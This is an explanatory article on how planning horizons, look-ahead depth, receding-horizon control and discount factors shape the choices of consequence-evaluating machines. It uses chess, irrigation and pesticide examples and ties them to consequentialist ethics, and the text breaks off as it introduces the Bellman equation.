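# Finite horizons and discount factors in machines that evaluate consequences

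## How a machine evaluates consequences, and why it has to stop

Many computer programs choose an action by predicting the results of each option and taking the option with the best results. Chess programs work this way, and so do many robots and the controllers that run chemical plants. After a certain number of steps or length of time, called the horizon, each program stops adding results or gives later ones so little weight that they no longer affect the choice. Changing the horizon can reverse the choice even when every prediction stays the same. Engineers often shorten horizons to save computing time, but the horizon also determines which gains and losses count, so setting it is a matter of ethics as well as engineering.

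### The parts of the calculation

An irrigation controller on a vegetable farm is a simple example of a machine that evaluates consequences. Each morning it has two possible actions, opening a valve or leaving it shut. Its choice depends on how wet the soil is, how much water the tank holds, and how far the crop has grown. This information is its state. To compare the actions, the controller also needs a world model, which is a way to predict what each action would lead to, such as equations for how fast soil dries in warm weather.

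A reward is a number, set by the designer, that the system assigns to what happens at one step, such as −1 for each day the pump runs and +100 on the day of a good harvest. The return is the total of the rewards over time. On an ordinary day, opening the valve brings a lower reward than leaving it shut, so a controller that compared only that day's rewards would let the crop die. Watering gives a higher return because the total includes the harvest. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, such as "open the valve when soil moisture falls below 30 percent". The best policy has the highest return, or the highest average return when weather and other chance events affect the outcome.

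Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its policy by trial and error. Its standard formal model, the Markov decision process, consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another, which are assumed to depend only on the present state and the action. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the return first as a plain sum of rewards and then, for tasks that never end, as a sum in which later rewards weigh less. A plain sum of endless rewards can be infinite, and if two policies both have infinite totals, comparing the totals doesn't show which is better. Some reinforcement learning programs have no world model with which to simulate consequences, and instead learn from experience which actions tend to come before high returns. They still have a horizon because the return they learn to predict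 has one.

### What it would mean to count everything

Moral philosophy has a theory with much the same structure. The entry *Consequentialism* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines act consequentialism as the claim that an act is morally right if and only if it maximises the good, meaning that the total good minus the total bad is greater than for any other act open to the agent. Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, write this as a formula that a programmer would recognise:

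a* = argmaxₐ v(cₐ)

Here cₐ stands for the consequences of action a, v gives their value, and argmax picks the action whose consequences have the greatest value. When the outcome is uncertain, the formula uses an expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Card and Smith stress that cₐ covers all consequences, including distant ones. They ask the reader to picture the decision as a point where the universe branches, with each branch continuing from there.

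In one of their examples, a relative asks for a small personal loan. The obvious considerations are the cost to the lender and the friction a refusal would cause in the family, and in practice these will probably settle the matter. But the relative might use the money to start a business that affects thousands of people, and the lender might have given the same sum to somebody in greater need. The formula includes all of that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the traditional theory counts everything that would not have happened without the act. A narrower theory could leave out whatever comes about through another person's free choice or through coincidence. The entry's author knows of nobody who has developed such a theory, and it would in any case exclude consequences by the kind of causal link, not by when they occur.

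An old objection to consequentialism is that nobody can calculate all the consequences of an act for everyone and for all time. Most consequentialists agree, but reply that they offer the theory as a criterion of rightness, which an act meets or fails whether or not anyone has calculated its consequences, and not as a method for making decisions. The encyclopedia compares this to golf, in which physics governs the flight of the ball but golfers need not compute forces to play a shot. This reply may well save the theory, but it is less help to someone writing a program, because a program is a method for making decisions and has to finish its calculations before it can act.

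### How fast the search grows

The most direct way to compare courses of action is to lay them out as a tree. The present state is the root, each available action is a branch, and each resulting state branches again. With b options at every step, the tree has b^H branches at depth H. The irrigation controller has only two options a day, but that gives 1,024 possible schedules for ten days, about a billion for thirty, and roughly 10^110 for a year.

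Games drew computer scientists' attention to this growth early. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) estimates that chess has 35^80, or about 10^123, lines of play, assuming about 35 possible moves at each turn and 80 turns. The Lighthill Report of 1973, a British review of research on artificial intelligence, called this growth "combinatorial explosion" and treated it as the field's central failing.

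Alpha-beta pruning, which Plaat (2026) describes in *Learning to Play*, skips a line of play as soon as the opponent has a reply strong enough to rule it out. At best, it reduces the number of final positions examined to about the square root of the number in the full tree. With ten moves at each turn and a depth of six, the program examines about 1,000 final positions instead of 1,000,000, or it can search twice as deep as a plain search with the same effort. For chess, the square root is still more than 10^61. Plaat calculates that examining even 10^47 positions, at a billionth of a second each, would take about 3 × 10^30 years. The method also requires an opponent, so an irrigation controller, for example, could not use it.

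Chance widens the tree because one action may lead to any of several states. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2001), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, limit this branching by sampling a few random outcomes for each action and following only those. The computation needed for a single decision then does not depend on the number of states, which may even be infinite. It still grows exponentially with the horizon, and they showed that this is unavoidable without further assumptions about the problem. With two actions and three sampled outcomes for each, every state branches six ways, which gives about 60 million branches after ten steps. A working program would typically need many more than three samples per action.

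When the world is small, a program can plan without searching every branch of the tree. Many branches lead to the same state, so a program that keeps a table of states has to work out each state's value only once per step. If only ten levels of soil moisture and ten levels of the tank mattered, the controller would have 100 states, and planning a whole year would take about 73,000 calculations (100 states × two actions × 365 days), or a modest multiple of that if the weather is uncertain. Classical planning methods work this way, and the computation they need grows only in proportion to the horizon and the number of states. A long horizon becomes a computational problem when there are too many states to list, which happens as soon as the model has to include the farm's neighbours, the river downstream and the price of vegetables.

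Even perfect prediction would not remove the difficulty. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) considers a consequentialist whose oracle gives the exact moral value of any plan in a single operation. A plan may combine any of the available actions, each used at most once, and its value need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. With four actions, the consequentialist has to consult the oracle 15 times, or 64 times if their order matters. With ten actions, the figures are 1,023 and 9,864,100. These figures are for finding the provably best plan, and a program that accepts a fairly good one can often consult the oracle far fewer times. But then somebody has to decide how good the plan must be, and the paper argues that this is itself a moral question.

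### Three ways to cut off the sum

Designers limit how much distant consequences count in a machine's choices in three main ways. In fixed look-ahead, the program simulates a set number of steps and chooses by what happens within them, so a disaster one step past the limit has no effect on the choice. In receding-horizon planning, the program plans over a fixed window, takes the first step of the plan, then moves the window forward one step and plans again. In discounting, the program multiplies a reward's weight by a discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, for each step of delay, so weights shrink towards zero without a fixed last step.

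### Planning horizon and evaluation horizon

A made-up case shows how a cut-off can affect a decision. A program has to decide whether to spray a field with a pesticide. Spraying saves a crop, which gives 10 units of benefit now, but it does 1 unit of harm in each year from year 5 through year 30, say because the chemical reaches wells that nearby families drink from. That is 26 years of harm, so the true total is 10 − 26 = −16. Doing nothing scores 0. The units measure welfare on a single scale, the forecast is certain, and nothing further happens after year 30. None of these assumptions holds for real pesticides, but they leave the horizon as the only thing to disagree about.

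A program that adds up only the first four years scores spraying at +10 and doing nothing at 0, so it sprays. Whether this is a mistake depends on the program's goal, which its behaviour does not reveal. If its designers wanted it to minimise harm over the whole thirty years and limited the search to four because the computer was slow, the program has fallen 16 units short by its own standard, and a faster computer or a better search method would correct the choice. If they defined its goal as the best result over four years, the choice is correct by the program's standard, and more computing would not change it. Any objection would then have to be to the goal.

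The planning horizon is how far ahead the algorithm looks when it chooses, and the evaluation horizon is how far ahead consequences count when someone judges the choice. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) state the difference formally in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. The definition of the problem fixes the evaluation horizon, while the planning horizon is a setting of the algorithm and can differ from it. In their procedure, the program computes a policy using the planning discount factor, and the researchers then score that policy using the evaluation discount factor. They call its shortfall against the best possible policy the planning loss. If the world model is accurate, the only reason to accept such a loss is to save computation, though they find a further reason when the model comes from limited data.

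In most reinforcement learning, a single discount factor, γ, sets the horizon, as Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026) point out in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*. They give a small example of how its value can change the best policy. At a fork, one path gives 10 points immediately and the other gives 200 points four steps later. With γ at 0.4 the best policy takes the 10, and with γ at 0.5 it waits for the 200. A reader of the code cannot tell from the number 0.4 whether the designer thought later points mattered less or lowered γ to make the program run better.

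The literature treats the discount factor γ both as a preference about time and as a mathematical convenience. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists it as part of the problem, along with the rewards, and says that it "represents the value of time". *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) gives it two purposes: keeping endless sums finite, which is a mathematical convenience, and making a program reach its goal sooner, which is a preference. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that the discount factor should ideally come from the task, but that designers lower it even when the goal includes no discounting, because a lower γ makes performance much more stable with neural networks. An older survey, *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), calls discounting an elegant way to keep values bounded and adds that one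 should check that it is appropriate.

Fixed horizons can cause the same confusion. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) treats a finite horizon as a discount function that gives equal weight to every step up to the limit and none to later steps. This is convenient for proofs, but it turns a limit that may have been chosen to save computer time into a claim about which consequences matter.

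More computing power can lengthen the planning horizon to match the evaluation horizon where the two differ, but it cannot determine where the evaluation horizon should lie. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* presents a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computation, and even in that model the horizon remains the one significant arbitrary choice.

One possible reason for a short evaluation horizon is pure time preference, which means valuing the same welfare less only because it comes later. In the pesticide case, someone with this preference would consider a contaminated well in year 30 a smaller harm than the same contamination in year 5, even if it made the same number of people equally ill. Card and Smith doubt that there is any good reason to discount moral value in this way, though discounting is common in economics. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* repeats the usual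 economic argument, which is that an early reward is worth more if its owner can invest it. This argument doesn't require pure time preference, since a farmer without it could still prefer 1,000 euros this year to 1,000 next year because the money would earn interest in the meantime.

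## Finite look-ahead: searching a fixed number of steps

A program that uses fixed look-ahead expands every branch of the tree of options to a set depth of H steps. It scores the end point of each branch, usually by adding up the rewards along the way. It passes these scores back towards the root, giving each state the score of its best option, and then takes the action with the highest score.

In the pesticide case the tree has only two branches, because the program decides just once whether to spray. Doing nothing scores 0. Spraying scores 10 for the crop minus 1 for each year of harm inside the horizon, which comes to 10 − (H − 4) for any horizon H from year 5 to year 30. With a horizon of year 10, spraying scores +4, so the machine sprays. With a horizon of year 14, ten years of harm cancel the value of the crop and the two options tie, so the choice depends on something arbitrary, such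 as which option comes first in the program's list. With a horizon of year 15 or later, the score is negative and the machine does not spray.

A longer horizon does not always lead to a better choice. Suppose that spraying also produced a single benefit of 20 units in year 20, say because income from the crop paid for a clinic that opens then. The full total would be 10 − 26 + 20 = +4, so spraying would be better. A four-year search would choose spraying, but for the wrong reasons. A search of 15 to 19 years would reject it, because it would count much of the harm but not the benefit from the clinic.

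In a two-player game, a program has to pass scores back differently, because an opponent chooses half of the moves. *Computer Chess and Search* (Marsland, 1991) describes the standard method, minimax search. On the program's turns, a position takes the score of the best continuation for the program, and on the opponent's turns, the score of the worst. Suppose one move allows replies worth +5 and −4 to the program, and another allows replies worth 0 and +1. The first move scores −4 and the second 0, so the program plays the second.

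A chess program can rarely follow a line of play to the end of the game, so it stops at a maximum depth and scores the position there with a formula. The formula compares the values of the two sides' pieces and makes smaller adjustments for factors such as king safety. Programmers measure depth in plies, where one ply is one move by one side. With about 35 moves available in each position, a full search to five plies reaches about 52 million end positions.

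### The horizon effect

Berliner (1973) named a fault of this method the "horizon effect" in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*. Hans Berliner, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and former world correspondence chess champion, traced it to an interaction between the scoring formula and the rule that stops the search. Anything the formula cannot detect at the end point has no influence on the choice. One result is that the program misses losses after the last step, as the four-year search does with the pesticide.

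A fixed search depth can also make a program give up pieces to delay a loss it cannot avoid. The program can often lengthen a line of play by making a threat that the opponent has to answer. If the extra moves push the loss past the last ply searched, the program scores the line as though the loss never happened.

*Chess as Problem Solving* (Berliner, 1974) works through an example with a three-ply search, which *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (Friedel, 2020) retells in modern notation. Black's pawns are about to trap and capture a white bishop on a4, and White cannot prevent it. If the bishop retreats with 1.Bb3, Black replies 1...c4, which attacks it again and leaves it no safe square. This line fits inside the search, so the program scores it as a lost bishop.

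The program then tries 1.e5, a pawn move that attacks a black knight. If Black takes the bishop, White takes the knight, so Black does better to capture the pawn with 1...dxe5. White retreats with 2.Bb3, the third and last ply, so the search stops just before 2...c4, which traps the bishop. The program therefore scores this line as the loss of one pawn, which is better than losing a bishop, and plays 1.e5.

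On the next turn the bishop is in as much danger as before, and White has one pawn fewer. Berliner expected the program to continue with 2.Rxd7 Nxd7 3.Bb3, which gives up a rook for a bishop and again puts c4 beyond the search depth. On the usual scale, a pawn counts 1, a bishop 3 and a rook 5. White loses 1 point in the first delay and 2 in the second, which together equal the value of a bishop, and Black still captures the trapped one. Berliner had watched programs do this for five or six moves in a row and go from well ahead to a hopeless position.

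Human players could exploit the fault. Friedel, whose article first appeared in German in 1983, tested a commercial chess computer on a low setting in a position where the human could capture a knight but would then lose the game. Friedel moved the king elsewhere instead. The computer gave away pawns to delay a capture it could safely have allowed, and without those pawns it could no longer win.

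Berliner called such delays the negative horizon effect. In the positive horizon effect, a program takes a gain too early and in a poorer form, because the better form lies past the last ply. In one of Berliner's positions, a white pawn is close to becoming a queen. A three-ply search finds that pushing the pawn at once wins a knight, which Black has to give up to stop it. If White made two quiet bishop moves first, the pawn would be forced through and Black could not make that trade.

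### Searching on while a position is unsettled

Richard Greenblatt's 1967 chess program used an early remedy, following the best line for two more plies before accepting it. In the bishop case, this exposes the threat. Berliner objected that this extension detects only threats that take one move to carry out, and that searching deeper does not solve the problem because similar positions are easy to construct for any depth.

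When the ordinary search reaches its maximum depth, quiescence search continues with forcing moves, mainly captures, and applies the scoring formula only once the position has settled. Without this step, a program whose search stops just after its queen takes a protected rook would count the rook as won and miss the recapture of the queen.

To keep the extra search short, the program has to skip most moves, and the horizon effect can recur when a skipped move matters. The program in Berliner's bishop case ran a quiescence search, but it examined only captures, so it skipped c4, which is not a capture. Marsland reported that programs with better quiescence searches suffered less, though in 1991 all of them still showed the effect.

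Selective extensions follow particular lines deeper than the rest. Many chess programs added a ply whenever a move gave check. Singular extensions, which the developers of the chess machine Deep Thought proposed in 1988, add depth where one move is much better than every alternative, because the whole score then depends on that move. Berliner built a program that applied the same rules throughout the search, with no separate quiescence stage. It regularly followed lines to ten plies, when the best programs of the time managed five. It did well on tactical puzzles but played complete games poorly, which Berliner attributed to gaps in its chess knowledge.

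All these methods need some sign of trouble in the end position, such as a piece under attack in chess. In the pesticide case, the field looks settled in year 4, with the crop sold and the wells still clean. A program would search further only if its designer had programmed it to do so when chemicals are moving through the soil.

### Adding an estimate of everything later

A terminal value is an estimate, added at the end of the look-ahead, of everything that comes after it. The chess formula is a crude one, because the balance of pieces helps to forecast who will win. For a program that collects rewards, the score of a plan becomes:

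score = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γ^(H−1) r_(H−1) + γ^H V(s_H)

Here r₀ to r_(H−1) are the predicted rewards of the first H steps, s_H is the predicted state after those steps, and V(s_H) is the terminal value of that state. The discount factor γ is 1 if later rewards count in full.

If V were exact, giving the best return obtainable from each state onwards, the formula would account for the entire future whatever the value of H, and even a one-step search would choose correctly. In the pesticide example, with γ = 1, a four-year search collects +10 and adds an exact terminal value of −26 for the sprayed field. The total is −16, so the machine does not spray, even though it has simulated none of the harm.

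Any error in V is an error in the estimated value of everything after H. The four-year search chooses not to spray whenever its terminal value for the sprayed field is below −10. An estimate of −12 therefore leads to the right choice, even though it misses more than half the harm, while an estimate of −9 leads to the wrong one. Stopping the search at H without a terminal value is equivalent to using an estimate of 0 for every state.

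If every terminal value is within ε of the truth and the program predicts everything else exactly, the error in each plan's score is at most γ^H ε. The chosen plan can therefore fall short of the best by at most 2γ^H ε, because the error may raise the score of a worse plan and lower that of the best one. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for a planner that steers a machine away from unsafe states, showing that its shortfall shrinks exponentially as the search deepens. The decrease is slow when γ is close to 1. At 0.99, six steps leave 94 percent of the error in the score and twenty steps leave 82 percent. Without discounting, extra depth helps only if the estimates are more accurate for later states, as they may be near the end of a game.

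Banerjee and colleagues illustrate the benefit of a terminal value with a vehicle that has to steer around an obstacle. Two routes look equally good within the planning window, but a puddle that would reduce the reward lies just beyond one of them, and the terminal value leads the planner to choose the other. *CarlHOI* (2026) gives a similar example for humanoid robots that handle objects. Its planner simulates 1.5 seconds of movement. A detour around a wall first takes the robot farther from its goal, so it can look like a mistake in that time. The planner adds the average of five learned estimates of later reward, so a detour can score well.

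Most current planners of this kind learn the terminal value from experience. After a trial, the program adjusts its estimate for a state towards the sum of the rewards that followed and its estimate for a state some steps later. Over many trials, late rewards come to affect the estimates for early states, so the terminal value can cover consequences far beyond any look-ahead, but only those that occur in the program's experience. If the spraying machine had learned from farm records that stop after four years, and had treated the end of a record as the end of all rewards, it would have learned nothing about the wells. The terminal value also depends on how the program describes a state, so it cannot reflect the chemical in the soil if the description of a field leaves it out.

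*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) shows how much can depend on how a planner scores the end point. The program had to reach a goal in a world of two rooms joined by a door. Its planner simulated 25 steps and preferred the plan whose predicted end state was closest to the goal, measuring closeness in the world model's internal representation of images. The program reached 94 percent of goals 25 steps away, but only 26 percent of goals 100 steps away. The cause was the measure of closeness, not the world model, whose predictions stayed fairly accurate for at least 75 steps. The measure stopped distinguishing between states far from the goal and, at the greatest distances, rated some farther states as closer. In 26 of the 37 failures, the program finished farther from the goal than it had started.

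Singh then replaced only this end score, using a learned estimate of how many steps separate a state from the goal. Success on the distant goals rose from 26 to 98 percent, with the planner still simulating 25 steps. A score based on straight-line distance reached 88 percent, since it did not account for the wall. These figures come from 50 trials each in one very simple world. On a second world model, whose predictions were less accurate, the learned estimate raised success only from 14 to 34 percent, while straight-line distance reached 70 percent. *Time-to-Goal* (2026) supports the main finding: it added a similar learned estimate, 1.6 percent of the size of the world model, and substantially improved planning on long tasks without changing the model itself.

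### How far current planners look ahead

Planners that learn their own world model often look only a few steps ahead. TD-MPC2, a widely used planner that also learns a terminal value, looks three steps ahead in its official configuration, according to *HaM-World* (2026), which ran it with five. DreamerV3, another well-known system, simulates 15 steps during training to improve a policy, then follows that policy without searching when it acts.

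*HaM-World* presents a planner of its own, which looks six steps ahead by default. To find out whether a longer search would help, the researchers varied the horizon after training, without changing the model, on four simulated control tasks:

| Task | Return at 6 steps | Best horizon (return) | Return at 20 steps | Planning time at 20 steps, against 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 58.9 | 12 steps (63.6) | 61.7 | 4.6 times |
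| Running | 184.4 | 14 steps (196.2) | 168.1 | 3.3 times |
| Spinning an object | 254.0 | 6 steps (254.0) | 36.0 | 3.2 times |
| Reaching a target | 150.6 | 6 steps (150.6) | 126.0 | 3.3 times |

The best horizons were between 6 and 14 steps, and performance on three of the four tasks was worse at 20 steps than at 6. *HaM-World* attributes the decline to world-model errors that build up with each simulated step. The planner also tried the same number of candidate plans at every horizon, which covers long plans less thoroughly than short ones and may have contributed to the decline. These planners can work with few steps partly because they plan again after every action and use a terminal value to estimate what comes after the last simulated step.

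A six-step planning horizon is therefore a poor guide to how far ahead consequences count in such a system. *HaM-World* sets γ to 0.99. If rewards arrived at a steady rate forever, the six simulated steps would supply about 6 percent of a plan's score, and the terminal value would supply the other 94 percent.

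## Receding-horizon planning: look ahead, take one step, look again

*HaM-World* and the other planners that replan after every action use receding-horizon planning, which control engineers call model predictive control. Chemical plants have used it since the 1970s.

### The control loop

*Nominal Model Predictive Control* (Grüne, 2013) describes the loop that the controller runs at every step. The controller measures the current state, computes the sequence of N actions with the lowest predicted cost, and applies the first action. The window then moves forward one step. Control engineers usually minimise a cost, which is a reward with its sign reversed.

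With a ten-day window, the irrigation controller would plan ten days of valve settings each morning, carry out only that day's setting, and measure the soil again the next morning. If the forecast rain did not fall, the new plan would start from the soil's actual moisture. A controller that followed its first ten-day schedule to the end would not adjust for the missing rain. Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl (2017) point out in their standard textbook, *Model Predictive Control*, that a controller with an exact model, a known state and no outside disturbances would not need this feedback.

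Engineers also value the method because it accounts for limits. A valve opens only so far, and a reactor must stay below a certain temperature. Rawlings and colleagues recommend treating equipment limits as absolute, but letting the controller exceed a temperature limit with a large penalty. Otherwise a disturbance could push the temperature over the limit and leave the controller with no permitted plan.

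The method also saves computation, because it solves the problem only for the system's current state and needs no table of every possible state. The idea dates from 1963, but computers were too slow to make it practical until engineers applied it to chemical processes, which change slowly enough to leave time for the calculation. In 2011, Grüne and Pannek reported in *Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* that its use was growing in cars, where the controller has to replan much more often.

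### When a short window is safe

A controller is stable if it brings the system back to its target after a disturbance and keeps it near the target from then on. In 1960 the engineer Rudolf Kalman warned colleagues not to assume that an optimal controller must be stable. Rawlings and colleagues illustrate this with a system that settles down when left alone. When they add a controller with a five-step horizon, the system's deviation from its target grows by about 31 percent per step. With a seven-step horizon the deviation shrinks by about 1 percent per step, and with an infinite horizon it shrinks by about a third per step.

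The cost function in this example depends mainly on one measured output, with only a tiny penalty on the system's internal state. The controller can hold the output near zero by letting the internal state grow, which adds very little to the total cost over five steps. The textbook uses numbers chosen to provoke this fault, but any controller with a short window can run into it when the harm from an action builds up slowly.

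One standard remedy is a terminal constraint, which requires every plan to end in a safe set of states. Suppose a delivery cart plans two seconds ahead but needs three seconds to stop from full speed. Without the constraint, it may drive at full speed until a wall is two seconds away, when it is too late to brake. If every plan has to end with the cart at rest, it never goes too fast to stop within two seconds.

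Engineers often combine the constraint with a terminal cost, the cost version of a terminal value. Grüne shows that the combination works if, from every state in the safe set, some permitted action keeps the system in the set and lowers the terminal cost by at least the cost of that step. After the controller takes the first step of a plan, the remaining steps plus one such action form a complete plan for the new window. That plan obeys all the limits, and its total cost is lower than the old plan's by at least the cost of the step just taken. The best new plan is at least as good, so the predicted total keeps falling until the system reaches its target. The proof requires an accurate model and a step cost that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else.

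Banerjee and colleagues use a similar constraint in their safe planner. Every state in a plan must be recoverable, meaning that a simple backup rule, such as braking hard, can bring the machine to a safe stop from there. An earlier method handed control to the backup rule whenever a learned policy proposed something unsafe. This prevented collisions but often left the machine stopped in front of an obstacle. Planning through recoverable states instead reduced safety interventions by 76 percent and raised returns by 29 percent across 13 test tasks.

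*Model Predictive Control for Constrained Linear Positive Systems on Graphs* (2026) explains that terminal constraints generally reduce the set of starting states from which the controller works, and that a large set typically requires a long window. The paper therefore leaves out terminal constraints and calculates how long the window must be for the controller to be stable without them.

Grüne gives a general formula for this. Suppose that, from any state, the best plan of any length costs at most M times the cheapest single step from that state. If M is the same for plans of every length, the formula simplifies to:

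α = 1 − (M − 1)^N / (M^(N−1) − (M − 1)^(N−1))

If α is positive, the controller is stable, and its total cost over unlimited time is at most 1/α times the lowest possible. With M = 3, windows of two or three steps give no guarantee. The cost is guaranteed to be at most 6.3 times the optimum with a window of four steps, 1.4 times with six, and 1.06 times with ten. *Analysis of unconstrained nonlinear MPC schemes with time varying control horizon* (2010), which derived a formula of this kind, reports that earlier proofs showed only that some sufficiently long window would work.

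### Replanning repeats a short-sighted choice

Suppose that repairing a machine costs 3 now and brings a gain of 1 in each of the next 20 steps. The true value of the repair is −3 + 20 = +17. A planner that counts only the present step and the next two scores it at −3 + 1 + 1 = −1, against 0 for doing nothing, so it leaves the machine alone. At every later step it finds the machine unchanged and gets −1 again, so it never makes the repair. Feedback doesn't help, because it corrects prediction errors and this planner already predicts everything inside its window correctly.

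If the planner counted three steps after the current one, the two options would tie at 0, and with four the repair would score +1. Grüne's formula gives a similar answer for a repair that lasts forever. If each missed gain counts as a cost of 1, leaving the machine unrepaired costs 1 per step, while repairing it costs at most 4 in total. M is therefore 4, and the guarantee starts at a window of six steps, one more than the planner needs. With the three-step window, the planner would also choose the repair if the repaired machine had a terminal value above 1.

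### Plans that the planner does not keep

The planner in the repair example is at least predictable, since it plans to do nothing and does nothing. Other planners plan to act at the next step but put it off again when that step comes. They lack time consistency, which means sticking to an earlier plan when the planner has learned nothing new. An irrigation controller that planned to wait for rain, but waters because none came, is still time-consistent, since the lack of rain is new information.

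*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives an extreme case in which an agent can collect a reward once, at a time of its choosing. The reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on, rising toward 1. An agent that counts only the present step and the next one prefers to wait for the 2/3. At the second step it compares 2/3 now with 3/4 one step later and waits again. The same thing happens at every step, so it never collects the reward.

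By contrast, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 and no cut-off collects when it planned to. Discounted to the first step, the rewards at the first four steps are worth 0.50, 0.60, 0.61 and 0.58, so the agent plans to collect at the third step and does so when it gets there.

The economist Robert Strotz had explained the difference in 1955, in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*. He considered a person who weights future satisfactions by how far away they are and who can reconsider the plan at any time. The person will confirm the original plan in every situation only if the passage of time multiplies all the remaining weights by the same number. The weights of any two future dates then keep the same ratio, so the ranking of plans cannot change. Only weights of the form k^t, which discount at a constant rate, have this property.

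A sliding cut-off breaks the condition. At step 0, a planner with a three-step window gives steps 0, 1 and 2 a weight of 1 and step 3 a weight of 0. At step 1, it gives step 3 a weight of 1, though nobody has learned anything new about the consequences at that step. With a discount factor of 0.9, step 3 weighs 0.9 times as much as step 2, no matter which earlier step the planner is at.

A time-consistent planner can still be short-sighted. With a discount factor of 0.5, the repair is worth about −2, so the planner consistently refuses it. With 0.9, the repair is worth about +4.9. Lattimore and Hutter note that game-playing programs with a fixed search depth, a kind of sliding window, seldom show serious inconsistency in practice, presumably because few games reward endless waiting.

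### The Procrastinator's Peril

An agent can also procrastinate without any cut-off. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, describes an agent that chooses at each step between work and play. Play gives a reward of 0.5, and its discount factor is 0.5, so the agent cares mostly about playing today. Work gives 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9, so work tomorrow counts almost as much as work today. The agent adds the two discounted totals:

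| Plan | Value at the first step |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |

The agent plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. Tomorrow it faces the same table, so it plays again. It ends up playing forever, the worst of the four plans.

Each objective has a constant discount rate and would be time-consistent by itself, but their sum is not. Seen from today, tomorrow's play has a weight of 0.5 and tomorrow's work a weight of 0.9, but when tomorrow comes, both have a weight of 1. More generally, Pitis proves that when objectives have different discount factors, no method of combining them can meet the usual conditions of rational choice and stay time-consistent, unless the weights depend on what the agent has already done.

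In the example, the agent could carry its weights forward. After one step of play, it would keep a weight of 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from then on would score 2.70, and playing once more before working would score 2.68, so the agent would start work as planned.

### Ways to prevent postponement

Strotz called the habit of putting off unpleasant tasks the "mañana effect" and described two responses to it. One is to precommit by removing one's later options or attaching a penalty to them. Strotz took a nine-month academic salary in twelve instalments and gave up the interest. The other is to expect one's own lapses and choose the best plan one will actually follow. If Lattimore and Hutter's waiting agent expected to put the reward off again at the next step, it would compare 1/2 now with nothing and take the 1/2.

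A machine can commit itself by carrying out several steps of a plan before it replans. If the waiting agent carried out both steps of its first plan, it would collect 2/3. Commitment doesn't help the planner in the repair example, because none of its plans includes a repair. Committing also gives up some of the feedback that makes model predictive control useful. Similarly, Strotz thought that people rarely bind themselves because the future is uncertain and they will give something up to keep their options open.

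Engineers use commitment, which means carrying out several planned steps before replanning, for plants that run at the lowest cost in a repeating cycle. According to *Linearly discounted economic MPC without terminal conditions for periodic optimal operation* (2022), a controller with no terminal conditions gets close to the best average cost as its window grows if the best operation is a steady state, but not always if it is a cycle. *Periodic optimal control of nonlinear constrained systems using economic model predictive control* (2020) describes a system that should alternate between two states but stays in a third state forever under some controllers with plausible constraints. One solution is to commit to a full cycle of planned steps. The controller in the 2022 paper instead replans at every step and gives later steps in the window steadily less weight.

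Pitis notes that under full commitment the first step's preferences determine all later choices, and suggests two compromises. The agent can reset its weights every N steps, which in the work-and-play example leads to one step of play in every N, or it can blend the weights it carries forward with a fresh set at each step. Pitis tested the blend on a version of the example in which the agent gradually comes to value occasional play. Judged by the first step's preferences, an agent that used only fresh weights scored 2.635 out of a possible 3.200, and one that kept 98 percent of its earlier weights at each step scored 3.198. The second agent still eventually switched to playing once every ten steps.

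A window with a fixed end date also avoids inconsistency. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent is time-consistent exactly when its weights at each step are a constant multiple of its original weights for the same dates. An agent that counts everything up to a fixed date and nothing afterwards meets this condition. With ten steps in total, the waiting agent would collect 10/11 at the last one. The planner in the repair example would repair the machine at once if the end were more than three steps away. But somebody has to know the end date, and removing it can bring the postponement back. Hutter (2006) shows in *General Discounting versus Average Reward* that the best time to collect gets later without limit as the agent's lifetime grows, and that an immortal agent that does not discount never collects.

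For the same reason, adding a terminal value does not stop the agent from waiting forever unless the agent discounts future rewards. Without discounting, the chance to collect later is always worth almost 1, which is more than any reward available now. With a discount factor, the agent could use an exact terminal value to decide when to stop waiting.

An agent whose weights do not fall at a constant rate can also stay consistent if it ties them to fixed dates and keeps track of the time. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) tested such an agent on 50 Atari video games. The agent scored higher than a standard agent with a discount factor of 0.99 in 40 of them, with a median improvement of 51.3 percent. The standard agent did not receive the time step as an input, which may account for part of the gap.

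## Discounted reward: what a discount factor does and why it is used

In a task with no natural end, discounting keeps the return finite and lets the standard learning algorithms converge. An agent that discounts at a constant rate also keeps to its plans, but programmers rarely choose discounting for that reason.

### The discounted return and the Bellman equation

A program with discount factor γ adds up its rewards as

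G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now and r₃ the reward three steps later. Suppose that no reward is larger than Rmax. The return then cannot exceed Rmax × (1 + γ + γ² + …), and for any γ below 1 the sum in brackets equals 1/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 100, as much as 100 steps without discounting. Researchers therefore call 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon.

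Every term after the first contains a factor of γ, so the return from now on equals the present reward plus γ times the return from the next step on. For the best policy, this gives the Bellman equation:

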